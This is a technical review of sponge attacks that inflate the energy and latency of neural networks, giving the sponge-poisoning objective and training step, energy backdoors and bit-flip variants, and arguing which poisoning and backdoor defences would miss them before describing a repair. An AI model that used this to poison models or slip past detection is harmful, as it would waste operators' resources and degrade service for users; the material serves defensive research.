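# Defences against sponge attacks that raise the energy cost of neural networks, and where data-poisoning countermeasures fall short

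## How an attacker raises the energy cost of a neural network

A sponge attack makes a neural network use more energy or time for each answer while leaving the answers largely correct. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Sponge Examples*. They searched for inputs of ordinary size that pushed a trained network's energy use or response time towards its maximum. On language models, such inputs often multiplied both by about 30. A 50-character text slowed Microsoft Azure's translation service from one millisecond to as much as six seconds. The effect on image classifiers was much weaker. Later attacks altered the network itself, through its training or its stored weights, instead of the input.

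Security engineers sort harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns integrity, where the attacker wants a wrong answer, such as when a car's vision system mislabels a stop sign. A sponge attack harms availability. The answer may be right, but the battery runs flat early, the server handles fewer users, or the answer arrives too late to be useful. Gu, Gao and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that a monitor that tracks only the quality of the answers may never flag the attack.

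In network flooding, the familiar attack on availability, the attacker sends so many requests that bandwidth or server connections run out. Operators counter this with rate limits and traffic filters, but these do little against a sponge attack, because a single well-formed request of normal size can trigger a disproportionate amount of computation. The closest equivalent in older software is an attack that uses a short text string to make a badly written pattern matcher run an enormous search.

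### Why one inference can cost more than another

An inference is one run of a trained network on one input. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) point out in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* that the number of multiplications per inference in a plain dense network hardly depends on the input. An attacker can therefore do little to raise the energy such a network uses. Attackers have more opportunity when engineers have designed a network to do less computation on some inputs, or when its intermediate results determine how much computation follows.

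Zeros are the most studied source of energy savings. Each layer of a network produces a list of intermediate values called activations, and many networks pass these through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero for a given input. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so chip designers have proposed accelerators that omit these multiplications, a technique called zero-skipping. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites the designers of one such accelerator, Cnvlutin, who found that on average 44 per cent of a network's operations involved a zero and estimated that skipping them halved energy use. An attacker can remove that saving by turning zeros into small positive numbers. However, the saving depends on the hardware. Gu and colleagues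 note that the standard dense routines on ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, so an attacker may have no saving to remove on such a machine.

Other networks save computation by stopping early. A multi-exit network has several output points along its depth, and it skips the remaining layers once an exit gives a confident answer. If an attacker keeps the confidence low at each exit, the network runs all its layers on every input.

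In object detectors, an attacker can also target non-maximum suppression, the step that compares the candidate boxes the network proposes around possible objects and deletes duplicates. In common implementations, the computation this step needs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that produces thousands of false detections can slow this step even though the network itself does no extra work.

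Language models write their output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time until they produce a marker that ends the text. Each extra token requires another pass through the model. The number of tokens in the input matters too. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia", which a common English dictionary of fragments splits into 4 tokens. One typing mistake raises that to 7, and a string of the same length with slashes between the letters becomes 16. A filter that counts characters would not distinguish between these strings.

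### Bottleneck and delivery channel

Gu and colleagues separate two things that earlier work tended to run together. The bottleneck is the part of the computation whose cost the attack inflates. The delivery channel is the route by which the attack arrives: an input, the training data, the training procedure, the weights, or text that a system retrieves while it works. Almost any channel can lead to almost any bottleneck, as the examples below show. (A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger.)

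| Bottleneck | Reached through an input or retrieved text | Reached through training or weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Sponge example | Sponge poisoning; edited bias values |
| Early exits | Altered image that keeps confidence low | Poisoned training of a multi-exit network |
| Candidate boxes | Altered image, or a pattern projected into the scene | Backdoor; flipped bits in stored parameters |
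| Output length | Prompt or retrieved document that prolongs the answer | Backdoor; flipped bits that suppress the end marker |

The separation helps in judging defences. A limit on the work at a bottleneck can remain effective however the attack entered, but a defence that inspects only one channel does not protect against an attack through another, even if both attacks cause the same extra computation.

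The channel also determines how long the harm lasts and how much work the attacker must do. A sponge example raises the energy use of only the request that carries it, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each request or repeat old ones, which a system that remembers past queries could notice and block. Cinà and colleagues give this as their reason for moving the attack into training, which makes every ordinary input take more energy to process. *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) targets the same bottleneck after training, by editing the finished model. The attack raises selected bias values, which are constants that a layer adds to its results before ReLU acts on them, so that fewer results fall below zero. The attack needed no more than 1 per cent of the training data and no retraining.

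### The energy ratio and its ceiling

Research on activation sparsity reports two quantities that are easy to confuse. The energy ratio describes a single model and is the estimated energy of an inference with zero-skipping divided by the estimated energy of the same inference without it. A ratio of 1 means that zero-skipping saves no energy. The energy increase compares two models and is the attacked model's energy divided by the clean model's, both with zero-skipping.

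As a simplified example, suppose an inference needs 100 multiplications, each using one unit of energy, and 40 of them have zero as a factor. This ignores the energy used to fetch numbers from memory.

- Clean model: zero-skipping leaves 60 multiplications, so the energy ratio is 60/100 = 0.6.
- Attacked model: the attacker has cut the zeros from 40 to 10, which leaves 90 multiplications and a ratio of 90/100 = 0.9.
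- Energy increase: 90/60 = 1.5, or 50 per cent more energy.

In the example, the attack can at most remove every zero, so that the model performs all 100 multiplications and the energy cost rises by a factor of 100/60, or about 1.67. More generally, if r is the clean ratio and r′ is the attacked one, the cost rises by a factor of r′/r. The energy without zero-skipping cancels out because both models have the same architecture and input size. Since r′ cannot exceed 1, the factor cannot exceed 1/r.

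The published results fit this prediction. Across the six model-dataset pairs that Cinà and colleagues attacked, the clean ratios ran from 0.627 to 0.767, which puts the ceilings between about 1.59 and 1.30. Their largest increase, 1.57, came from the model with the highest ceiling. The size of an increase therefore reflects how sparse the clean model was as well as how good the attack is. An attacked ratio of 0.98 would be an increase of 1.56 on a model that started at 0.63, but only 1.31 on one that started at 0.75. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which outputs small negative numbers where ReLU outputs zero, they found that the clean models already had ratios close to 1, leaving almost no saving for an attack to remove.

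This ceiling applies only to activation sparsity. A language model that writes ten times as many tokens performs many more operations, whether or not some are skipped, which is why increases by a factor of 30 are possible there but not with activation sparsity. The ceiling also comes from counting multiplications, which leaves out some physical effects. Shumailov and colleagues observe that a processor running hot slows itself down and can then use more energy overall.

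### The sponge-poisoning objective

Training normally adjusts a network's weights to reduce a task loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In sponge poisoning the attacker subtracts an energy term from that loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

Here w stands for the weights, D for the training set with its inputs x and labels y, L for the task loss and E for the energy term. P is a small subset of D that the attacker picks. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total both by reducing errors and by raising energy use. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two. Too large a value damages accuracy, which the victim may notice. A smaller value lets the attacker stay under an energy limit that the victim has announced in advance.

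What the attacker would like to put in place of E is simply the number of activations that are not zero. But a count jumps from 0 to 1 with nothing in between, and training works by following slopes. Cinà and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute:

$$E(x,w)=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\frac{\phi_{k,j}^{2}}{\phi_{k,j}^{2}+\sigma}$$

The symbol φ with indices k and j is the j-th activation in layer k, and σ (sigma) is a small positive constant. An activation of zero contributes 0, and one far enough from zero contributes close to 1. With σ at 0.0001, an activation of 0.01 contributes 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.99. If σ is too small, the curve becomes almost as abrupt as the count it replaces, and training stalls for the same reason.

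A poisoning attack works better when it maximises the number of active neurons rather than the size of their activations. Shumailov and colleagues had maximised activation size when crafting inputs. When Cinà and colleagues applied that measure to training, the energy increase ratio was mostly below 1, meaning that energy use fell, because active neurons became stronger and silent ones stayed silent. Maximising size also severely reduced one model's accuracy on a dataset of celebrity faces. A count rewards faint activations as much as strong ones, so it does not conflict with weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, and the poisoned network can stay accurate.

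The algorithm differs from ordinary training in one line. For a sample outside P, the program takes the usual step, w ← w − α∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the task loss and α is the step size. For a sample inside P, it takes the step w ← w − α(∇L − λ∇E). The attacker does not change the image or its label. P only determines when the program takes the altered step.

Later papers often describe this differently. Raptis and Stratigopoulos, for example, write of an adversary who controls "a fraction of the training data". The original paper can be read this way because its tables give a percentage of controlled samples, while its description of the attacker refers to gradient updates. The journal version, *Energy-latency attacks via sponge poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2025), is clearer and assumes control of "only a few model updates during training". *Energy-Latency Attacks to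 On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same algorithm to models on devices, again using the altered step on a chosen portion of the samples. Cinà and colleagues leave for future work the case of an attacker who can supply data but cannot change the learning algorithm.

To carry out the attack as published, an attacker must run the training or contribute updates to it. Adding a few pictures to a public dataset is not enough. An attacker could run the training if a company with little computing power hands its data to a contractor, or contribute updates in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model together. In the experiments, the attacker controlled 5 to 15 per cent of the updates. Te Lintelo and colleagues class sponge poisoning as an attack that needs the whole training procedure. A company that used a contractor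 would still have its original dataset, and could check every image in it without finding anything wrong.

### Simulated energy and physical hardware

Most of the numbers on activation sparsity come from a simulator written by Shumailov and colleagues and also used by Cinà and colleagues and te Lintelo and colleagues. It counts the arithmetic operations and memory accesses in one inference, assigns an amount of energy to each, and then repeats the estimate without the energy for multiplications by zero. The reason for using a simulator was that temperature and other influences made the small differences between image inputs unreliable to measure on a real graphics processor. Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that the ratio of the two estimates does not depend on the simulator's assumptions about the energy of each operation. This is true of the overall scale, which cancels, but the ratio can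 still change with the energy of a memory access relative to that of a multiplication.

A more serious limit is that the hardware may not exist. Te Lintelo and colleagues state that none of the zero-skipping accelerators discussed in the earlier sponge papers had been "implemented in silicon". Their designers had tested them in simulation and estimated the energy with design software. The statement covers only five named designs (Bit Fusion, EIE, SCNN, Cnvlutin and Stripes) and leaves out Eyeriss, another accelerator that this literature cites. Even so, a reported increase of 1.57 was calculated for a type of machine, not measured on a physical chip. The estimates for spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses and are otherwise silent, have a similar weakness. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiply a count of operations by the published energy per operation of Intel's Loihi chip, without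 measuring the chip.

In an experiment on physical mobile phones by Paul and Kourtellis, cited by te Lintelo and colleagues, sponge poisoning lengthened inference by 13 per cent on average and drained the battery of low-end phones 15 per cent faster. These effects are modest, and they are weak evidence of how the same attack would affect a chip that skips zeros.

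## What poisoning countermeasures look for, and what an energy attack leaves to find

Researchers designed most countermeasures to poisoning for integrity attacks, in which the attacker wants wrong answers. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, compared defences against backdoors and found that several relied on assumptions about how a backdoor shows itself, for example that the trigger is small or has a fixed shape. According to *Mind Your Heart* (2022), a study of backdoors in multi-exit networks, the backdoored models in existing work also misbehave on inputs that carry the trigger. A model under an energy attack may not misbehave in this sense at all. The case for expecting conventional countermeasures to fail against energy attacks has two premises:

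1. A conventional countermeasure works by detecting wrong answers, unusual training samples or a label that the attacker favours.
2. An energy attack need not produce any of these.

If both premises are true, the countermeasure has nothing to act on. However, each premise holds for only some methods and attacks, and experiments cover only a few of the combinations.

### Filtering the training data

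A data filter removes suspicious samples before they can influence the finished model. Some filters compare a sample's label with the labels of similar samples and drop it if they disagree. Others drop samples on which the model's loss stays high. Another approach, which takes more computation, is to train the model twice, with and without a batch of samples, and reject the batch if it lowers accuracy on data the defender trusts.

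Sponge poisoning should pass all of these checks, because Cinà and colleagues changed the training step, not the data. The labels agree with those of similar images, and the loss falls as usual because the attacker also minimises it. Training twice and comparing the results does not help either, because the defender would use an unmodified program that takes the ordinary step on every image and so never reproduces the attack.

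Other energy attacks do leave traces in the data. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) classes sponge poisoning as an attack that assumes full control of training. Its example of an attack with only partial control is EfficFrog, a backdoor that keeps a multi-exit network running through its later layers. The attacker adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels, so a filter could find both the repeated pattern and the labels that do not match the images. The survey also covers an attack that adds samples the model can classify only with low confidence, so that training takes more passes through the data. A loss filter measures almost exactly this low confidence, although it would also drop clean samples that are difficult to classify. Poisoned text that teaches a language model to write very long answers is visible too, because the long answers are in the training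 set.

The second premise is thus true of an attack on the training step, but it is not true of energy attacks in general.

### Comparing samples inside the network

Some countermeasures run the training data through the trained model and inspect the activations. In activation clustering, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2019, the defender records the activations of the last layer before the output, then splits the samples of each class into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) explains that the method assumes poisoned and clean samples of the same class produce activations in different parts of the activation space. Suppose an attacker has put a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. The model recognises the poisoned pictures by the sticker and the clean speed-limit pictures by the sign itself, so the two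 kinds produce different activations under the same label.

K-means always returns two groups, so the defender must also measure how distinct they are. *Capacity Overflow* (2026), a study of backdoors in vision models, used the silhouette score, which compares a sample's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. It counted an attack as detected if the score exceeded 0.15 and group purity exceeded 0.75.

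Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, use the same kind of recording. For each class the defender subtracts the average activation vector from every sample's vector and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each sample then gets a score:

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Here hᵢ is the sample's activation vector and h̄ is the class average. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains. The method relies on a shift that only the poisoned samples share.

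Sponge poisoning raises activity on every input, whether or not the attacker used that input in training. When te Lintelo and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, a large image classifier, the share of positive activations rose by 10 to 50 per cent in every layer. Such a rise need not split a class. If the attack added the same vector c to every sample's activations, the class average would also rise by c, so neither h − h̄ nor the distances between samples, which k-means uses, would change. The real rise is less uniform, so this calculation is only a reason to expect a weak signal. There seem to be no published tests of either method on sponge poisoning.

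An energy backdoor may leave more to find. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, built a model that uses more energy only when an image carries the trigger. They trained it in two phases:

- In the first phase they gave all triggered images an extra class of their own, which forced the network to separate them from clean images.
- In the second phase they deleted the extra class, restored the true labels and continued training until the network classified the triggered images well.

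If some of the separation from the first phase survives the second, images of dogs with and without the trigger will share a label but fall into different groups, which activation clustering could detect. This is an inference from the training method. The defender also needs triggered images to cluster. If a company hands its data to a contractor, the contractor returns a model but keeps the triggered images, so clustering the company's own clean data would reveal nothing.

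### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs no poisoned samples. The defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a chosen class, and repeats the search for every class. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) gives the search for class k as

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \lVert \delta\odot m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta\big)=k\ \text{ for all } x$$

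For each class, the defender searches for a patch that makes the model assign images to that class. A mask marks which pixels to replace, and a second set of values gives their replacements. The search minimises the sum of the pattern's absolute values, which is low for a small or faint patch. A class with a planted trigger needs only a small patch, while other classes need one that covers much of the image. The defender then calculates an anomaly index for each class by dividing its patch size's distance from the median by the typical deviation. A class is flagged if its patch is unusually small and its index exceeds the cut-off, usually 2.0.

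The signal is unreliable even in integrity attacks. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) covers backdoors whose trigger succeeds less often than usual. With these backdoors, the target class's patch was no longer unusually small, and Neural Cleanse failed to distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. In *Capacity Overflow*, the index exceeded 2.0 on a traffic-sign dataset, but only because patch sizes varied from class to class, and the flagged class was not the attacker's target.

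An energy attack may have no target class. Sponge poisoning also has no trigger, so a search has no planted pattern to recover. The energy backdoor has a trigger, but Brachemi Meftah and colleagues trained the model to give triggered images their true labels. When the trigger appears in a picture of a dog, the model still answers "dog", so the trigger does not meet Neural Cleanse's constraint that a pattern move images into another class. Neural Cleanse would be optimising the wrong quantity. A defender could instead search for a pattern that raises resource use, and trigger searches have been tried on backdoors that raise it, but this still requires a trigger.

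STRIP, from Gao and colleagues in 2019, checks inputs while the model is in use. The defender blends a suspicious image with many clean ones and measures how much the model's predictions vary, using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. With ten classes, the entropy is about 2.3 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 0 if it gives one class all the probability. Blending two ordinary images usually produces an uncertain prediction, but the model keeps predicting the attacker's class when a blend contains a backdoor trigger, so the entropy is unusually low.

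*CUBA* (2025) provides the closest available evidence on an attack without a target label. It describes a backdoor that causes errors without steering them to one fixed class. Its triggered images had high entropy, and STRIP could not separate them from clean images. An energy backdoor that preserves the true label should defeat STRIP for the same reason, even though its answers are correct, unlike CUBA's. EfficFrog might even produce the opposite of the low entropy that STRIP flags, because the attacker trains the early exits to spread their probability evenly over the classes when the trigger is present, which gives those exits high entropy.

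STRIP is also a poor fit for energy attacks because of the energy it uses itself. In *Temporal Poisoning* each check used 100 blends. If every blend needs a full inference, checking one image takes about a hundred times the energy of classifying it, whereas the largest increase Cinà and colleagues achieved was 57 per cent. Te Lintelo and colleagues chose defences that run once, after training, to avoid constantly adding to the model's energy use.

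### Fine-tuning and pruning

Some countermeasures change the model without first checking whether anything is wrong with it. They could therefore work against an attack that cannot be detected, but only if they change the part of the model that the attack affected.

Liu and colleagues proposed fine-pruning in 2018, reasoning that a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs do not use. The defender runs clean data through the network, ranks the neurons by average activation, removes those that are mostly inactive and retrains briefly. In a sponge-poisoned network, the neurons that raise energy use are active on clean data, so fine-pruning would remove them last. There may also be few inactive neurons to remove, since te Lintelo and colleagues found layers in which more than 99 per cent of the activations were positive.

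Fine-pruning might work better against the energy backdoor than against sponge poisoning. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues trained the network to keep neurons inactive on clean images and activate them on triggered ones, which is the pattern that fine-pruning targets. It is unclear, however, how much there is to remove. On ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, 57.8 per cent of activations after ReLU were non-zero for clean images and 61.0 per cent for triggered ones. The difference may come from a few neurons that only the trigger activates, or from many neurons that fire slightly more often. Fine-pruning would work much better in the first case.

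Defenders usually apply fine-pruning to the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that scan an image for local patterns. Te Lintelo and colleagues point out that this cannot undo an energy increase that arises in earlier layers, where the networks they studied have most of their activations. They therefore tested only an adapted version, which set positive biases in the affected layers to zero. It reduced the effect of SkipSponge on some classifiers but did little against sponge poisoning in classifiers. Nobody appears to have tested the original form of fine-pruning, which ranks neurons by how inactive they are, against sponge poisoning.

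Fine-tuning alone means continuing to train on clean data with the ordinary task loss. There is little reason to expect this to restore the zeros, because an accurate model already has a low task loss, and that loss does not penalise small positive activations. Weight decay does not directly oppose the attack either, and in te Lintelo and colleagues' tests, weight decay strong enough to cut the energy also cut the accuracy. Adding a penalty on energy addresses the cause more directly, but training takes much longer.

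### Robust aggregation in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes, called an update, to a server, which normally averages the clients' updates. The server does not see the data, so it can check only the updates.

*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes several such checks. In one, the server tests updates on validation data to find clients that make the model worse. A sponge update that preserves accuracy would pass, and the server often has no validation data. A server with validation data could also count non-zero activations during the test to check for higher energy use. This suggestion follows from the method, but no test of it has been found.

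Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues in 2017, needs no validation data. Suppose there are m clients, of whom at most f are malicious. For each update δ with index i, the server finds the m − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert\delta_i-\delta_j\rVert^2$$

N(i) is the set of those nearest updates. The server keeps only the update with the lowest sum. With seven clients and one attacker, each sum has four terms. The proof that Krum resists f attackers requires m > 2f + 2.

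Yin and colleagues proposed the coordinate-wise trimmed mean in 2018. For each parameter, the server sorts the values from all clients, drops the same number from each end and averages the rest. A related rule uses the median instead.

Krum and the trimmed mean don't check accuracy, labels or triggers, so correct answers from a sponge-poisoned model don't affect them. Their effect depends on how far the attacker's update lies from the honest ones. In the notation of the sponge-poisoning algorithm, an honest client sends −α∇L after a single training step, and a sponge client adds αλ∇E to that. Honest updates also differ from each other, because the clients have different data. Krum should discard the sponge update if the added term is large compared with those differences, but may select it if the term is small. That would be worse than plain averaging, where the attacker's update is only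 one of m contributions, because the whole change to the model in that round would come from the attacker. The trimmed mean has a similar weakness, because a small shift that stays within the range of the honest values survives the trimming.

The attacker can make the addition smaller by lowering λ, but this also weakens the attack in each round. Many weak rounds might still add up to a large energy increase before training ends, but this would need testing. Cinà and colleagues present their attack as suitable for federated learning, but their experiments altered steps within a single training run and did not test a client repeatedly submitting updates to an aggregation rule. No published test of Krum or the trimmed mean against sponge updates has been found.

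Results on other attacks give some guidance. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compared the rules on models that monitor aircraft engines. Krum consistently rejected a backdoor update because it differed so much from the honest ones. Krum also recovered the model when two attackers coordinated, while the other rules did badly. With six clients, the test error was 84.0 under the trimmed mean and 37.3 under the median. With four clients, the two rules are identical, since dropping the highest and lowest values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. Krum's proof doesn't cover its success here, because it requires at least seven clients when two are attackers.

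A sponge update, like a backdoor update, adds a second objective to the task loss, so Krum might reject it too. But a sponge attack can work through small increases in activity across the network, without having to change the model's answers as a backdoor does on triggered inputs. Krum also has a drawback when the clients' data differ, because the server relies on a single client in each round. Under untargeted attacks, its error averaged 23.8 with a standard deviation of 10.0 between runs, and within a run it selected the same client regardless of the attack.

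### Certificates from partitioned data

A certified defence comes with a proof that a limited amount of poison cannot change a given prediction. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, the defender divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. A poisoned sample lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

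Suppose 50 models vote, and 35 choose "stop sign" while 15 choose "speed limit", a gap of 20 votes. Changing one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit" narrows the gap by 2, so nine poisoned samples leave a gap of at least 2 and "stop sign" still wins.

The proof covers the answer and does not cover the energy. Every vote could come out as it should while some of the models run at full cost. Partitioning does happen to limit the damage to activation sparsity, although this is a side effect and not part of the certificate. If poison reaches q of the k models and each model has a clean energy ratio r, the total energy rises by at most a factor of

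$$1+\frac{q}{k}\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

This assumes that the clean models all use the same amount of energy. With nine poisoned models out of 50 and a ratio of 0.627, the lowest that Cinà and colleagues report for a clean model, the rise in energy use is at most about 11 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a single model. But the defender has to run 50 models for every input, and if they are the usual size, this uses far more energy than the attack would add. The guarantee also assumes that the defender trains the models, because a contractor who controls the training program can poison all 50.

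### Lost accuracy and raised energy as warning signs

The second premise holds only if the attacker keeps the model accurate, which takes some care. Cinà and colleagues chose their attack settings separately for each model and dataset, using 100 validation images. In one case the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one, at about 80 per cent against 77. Te Lintelo and colleagues used the same settings for every model and dataset and got less consistent results. On German traffic signs, VGG-16 fell from 88 to 74 per cent accuracy, while ResNet-18 fell only from 93 to 92. The energy backdoor also reduced accuracy in its hardest test, on a dataset with 200 classes. One model classified 61 per cent of triggered images correctly, compared with 73 per cent for a clean model on clean images.

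A drop from 88 to 74 per cent is large enough to notice, but only if you know that 88 was achievable. A customer who paid a contractor to train the model may not know this. The same difficulty applies to energy. Clean energy ratios vary with the model and the dataset, so Cinà and colleagues argue that a customer could not work out the right level without training a clean model first.

In some cases there may be very little extra energy to detect. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* reports that sponge poisoning raised the estimated energy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 50.57 to 50.88 millijoules, or 0.6 per cent. Te Lintelo and colleagues report 22.6 per cent for the same model and dataset. The clean energy ratios also differ (0.87 in the survey against 0.75 in Cinà and colleagues' experiments), so the set-ups were probably not equivalent. An increase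 of 0.6 per cent would be hard to detect but would also do little harm.

The table lists the signal each method looks for and the result expected against an energy attack. The expected results are inferences from how the methods work, except where the last column lists a test.

| Method | Signal | Prediction for energy attacks | Tested on an energy attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filters | Wrong labels, high loss or harm to accuracy | Miss an altered training step; may find changed labels or very long texts | None found |
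| Activation clustering | Two distinct groups within a class | Misses sponge poisoning; may find an energy backdoor if the defender has triggered images | None found |
| Spectral signatures | A shift shared by some samples of a class | As for activation clustering | None found |
| Neural Cleanse | One class with an unusually small trigger | Fails if the trigger does not change the label or there is no trigger | None found on sponge poisoning; trigger searches exist for cost-raising backdoors |
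| STRIP | Low entropy when images are blended | Fails without a target label, and uses much energy itself | None found |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons that are silent on clean data | Misses sponge poisoning; may weaken an energy backdoor | Adapted version only, by te Lintelo and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | None needed | Little effect unless the loss penalises activity | With weight decay, by te Lintelo and colleagues; with an energy penalty, by Cinà and colleagues |
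| Krum | Distance between whole updates | Uncertain; depends on the size of the energy term | None found |
| Trimmed mean and median | Extreme values of single parameters | Uncertain; small shifts should survive | None found |
| Certificates from partitioned data | None needed | Protect the answer; no guarantee on energy | None found |

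## Repairing a poisoned image classifier by training its energy use back down

Fine-tuning a sponge-poisoned network on the task loss alone does little to encourage the return of its zero activations. Adding a penalty on energy use would encourage it. Cinà and colleagues tried this on six models they had poisoned themselves, then argued that most victims would lack the resources to do it.

### The poisoned models

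They trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters and VGG-16 with about 138 million, on three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes. GTSRB has 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. CelebA has 162,770 training images of celebrities, which they sorted into eight classes by whether the person was smiling, wore heavy makeup and had a slightly open mouth. Training lasted 100 epochs, or full passes through the training images.

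In the preprint's scenario, a customer hires a contractor to train a model and then checks its accuracy on images the contractor has never seen, so the attack must leave accuracy roughly unchanged. The table gives the results for the stronger of two attack settings, with the attacker controlling 15 per cent of the updates. The ceiling is 1 divided by the clean energy ratio.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, clean → poisoned (%) | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned | Energy increase | Ceiling |
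|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.3 → 90.9 | 0.749 → 0.922 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.0 → 87.9 | 0.689 → 0.894 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.7 → 92.9 | 0.767 → 0.967 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 93.3 → 93.2 | 0.708 → 0.956 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 76.2 → 78.1 | 0.673 → 0.978 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 77.1 → 79.7 | 0.627 → 0.984 | 1.57 | 1.59 |

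On CelebA, the attack removed about 96 per cent of VGG-16's energy saving from zero-skipping, cutting it from 37.3 per cent in the clean model to 1.6 per cent in the poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, it removed about two-thirds of the saving. Poisoning also made both CelebA models more accurate, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject either. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that accuracy rose because a network with more active neurons can use smaller weights, which makes its decisions smoother.

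Limiting the attacker's share of the updates would not have helped much. With 5 per cent of the updates instead of 15, the poisoned VGG-16 on CelebA still reached a ratio of 0.978. The weight λ on the energy term had a much larger effect. On GTSRB, with 5 per cent of the updates, raising λ from 1 to 10 increased VGG-16's ratio from 0.821 to 0.948 and lowered its accuracy by about two points.

The extra activity arose mainly in the ReLU layers and in max pooling, which keeps the largest value from each small region. The attack could add little in the convolutions, which rarely output an exact zero even in a clean network. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of nonzero values rose from about 50 to 90 per cent in the first ReLU layer, but by only about 10 percentage points in the last. On CelebA, the attack strongly affected all the ReLU layers. A repair therefore has to reach the early layers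 as well as the late ones.

### Reversing the sign of the energy term

The repair uses the attacker's own objective with one sign changed, so that the defender adds the energy term to the task loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x,y,w)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P} E(x,w)$$

For a sample in P, the training step becomes w ← w − α(∇L + λ∇E), which lowers both errors and activity. The defender now picks the subset P, which is 5 per cent of the samples in these experiments. Training starts from the poisoned weights and adjusts the whole network.

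The shape of E determines which activations the penalty removes. For a single activation φ, the slope of E is

$$\frac{dE}{d\phi}=\frac{2\sigma\phi}{(\phi^2+\sigma)^2}$$

With σ at 0.0001, the penalty's slope is 50 at an activation of 0.01 and only about 0.2 at 0.1, so it reduces weak activations much more strongly than strong ones. This suits the repair because the attack rewards any activation above zero, while weight decay discourages large ones. A larger σ extends the effect to stronger activations, which is consistent with Cinà and colleagues' observation that high values of σ set more activations to zero. Very small values made training unstable.

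With a large λ, the repaired models used less energy than normally trained ones but were too inaccurate to use. A neuron may also stop activating permanently, because ReLU is flat below zero and gives training no gradient to reactivate it.

Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned each of the six models for 100 epochs, with an initial step size a quarter of that used in the original training. The table below shows the share of the excess energy use removed, which is the fall in the energy ratio during repair divided by the rise the attack caused. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this share is (0.922 − 0.770)/(0.922 − 0.749), or 88 per cent.

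| Model and dataset | Energy ratio, poisoned → repaired | Clean ratio | Excess removed | Accuracy, poisoned → repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 → 0.770 | 0.749 | 88% | 90.9 → 90.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.894 → 0.713 | 0.689 | 88% | 87.9 → 85.5 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 0.967 → 0.858 | 0.767 | 55% | 92.9 → 92.7 |
| VGG-16, GTSRB | 0.956 → 0.912 | 0.708 | 18% | 93.2 → 90.3 |
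| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.978 → 0.564 | 0.673 | 136% | 78.1 → 78.0 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 0.984 → 0.555 | 0.627 | 120% | 79.7 → 78.7 |

The results vary widely. VGG-16 on GTSRB lost 2.9 points of accuracy in the repair and still used about 29 per cent more energy than the clean model. Both CelebA models ended up using less energy than their clean counterparts, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is possible because ordinary training does not optimise for low activity, so the clean model's energy ratio is not the lowest achievable. A developer could use the same penalty to reduce the energy use of an unpoisoned model.

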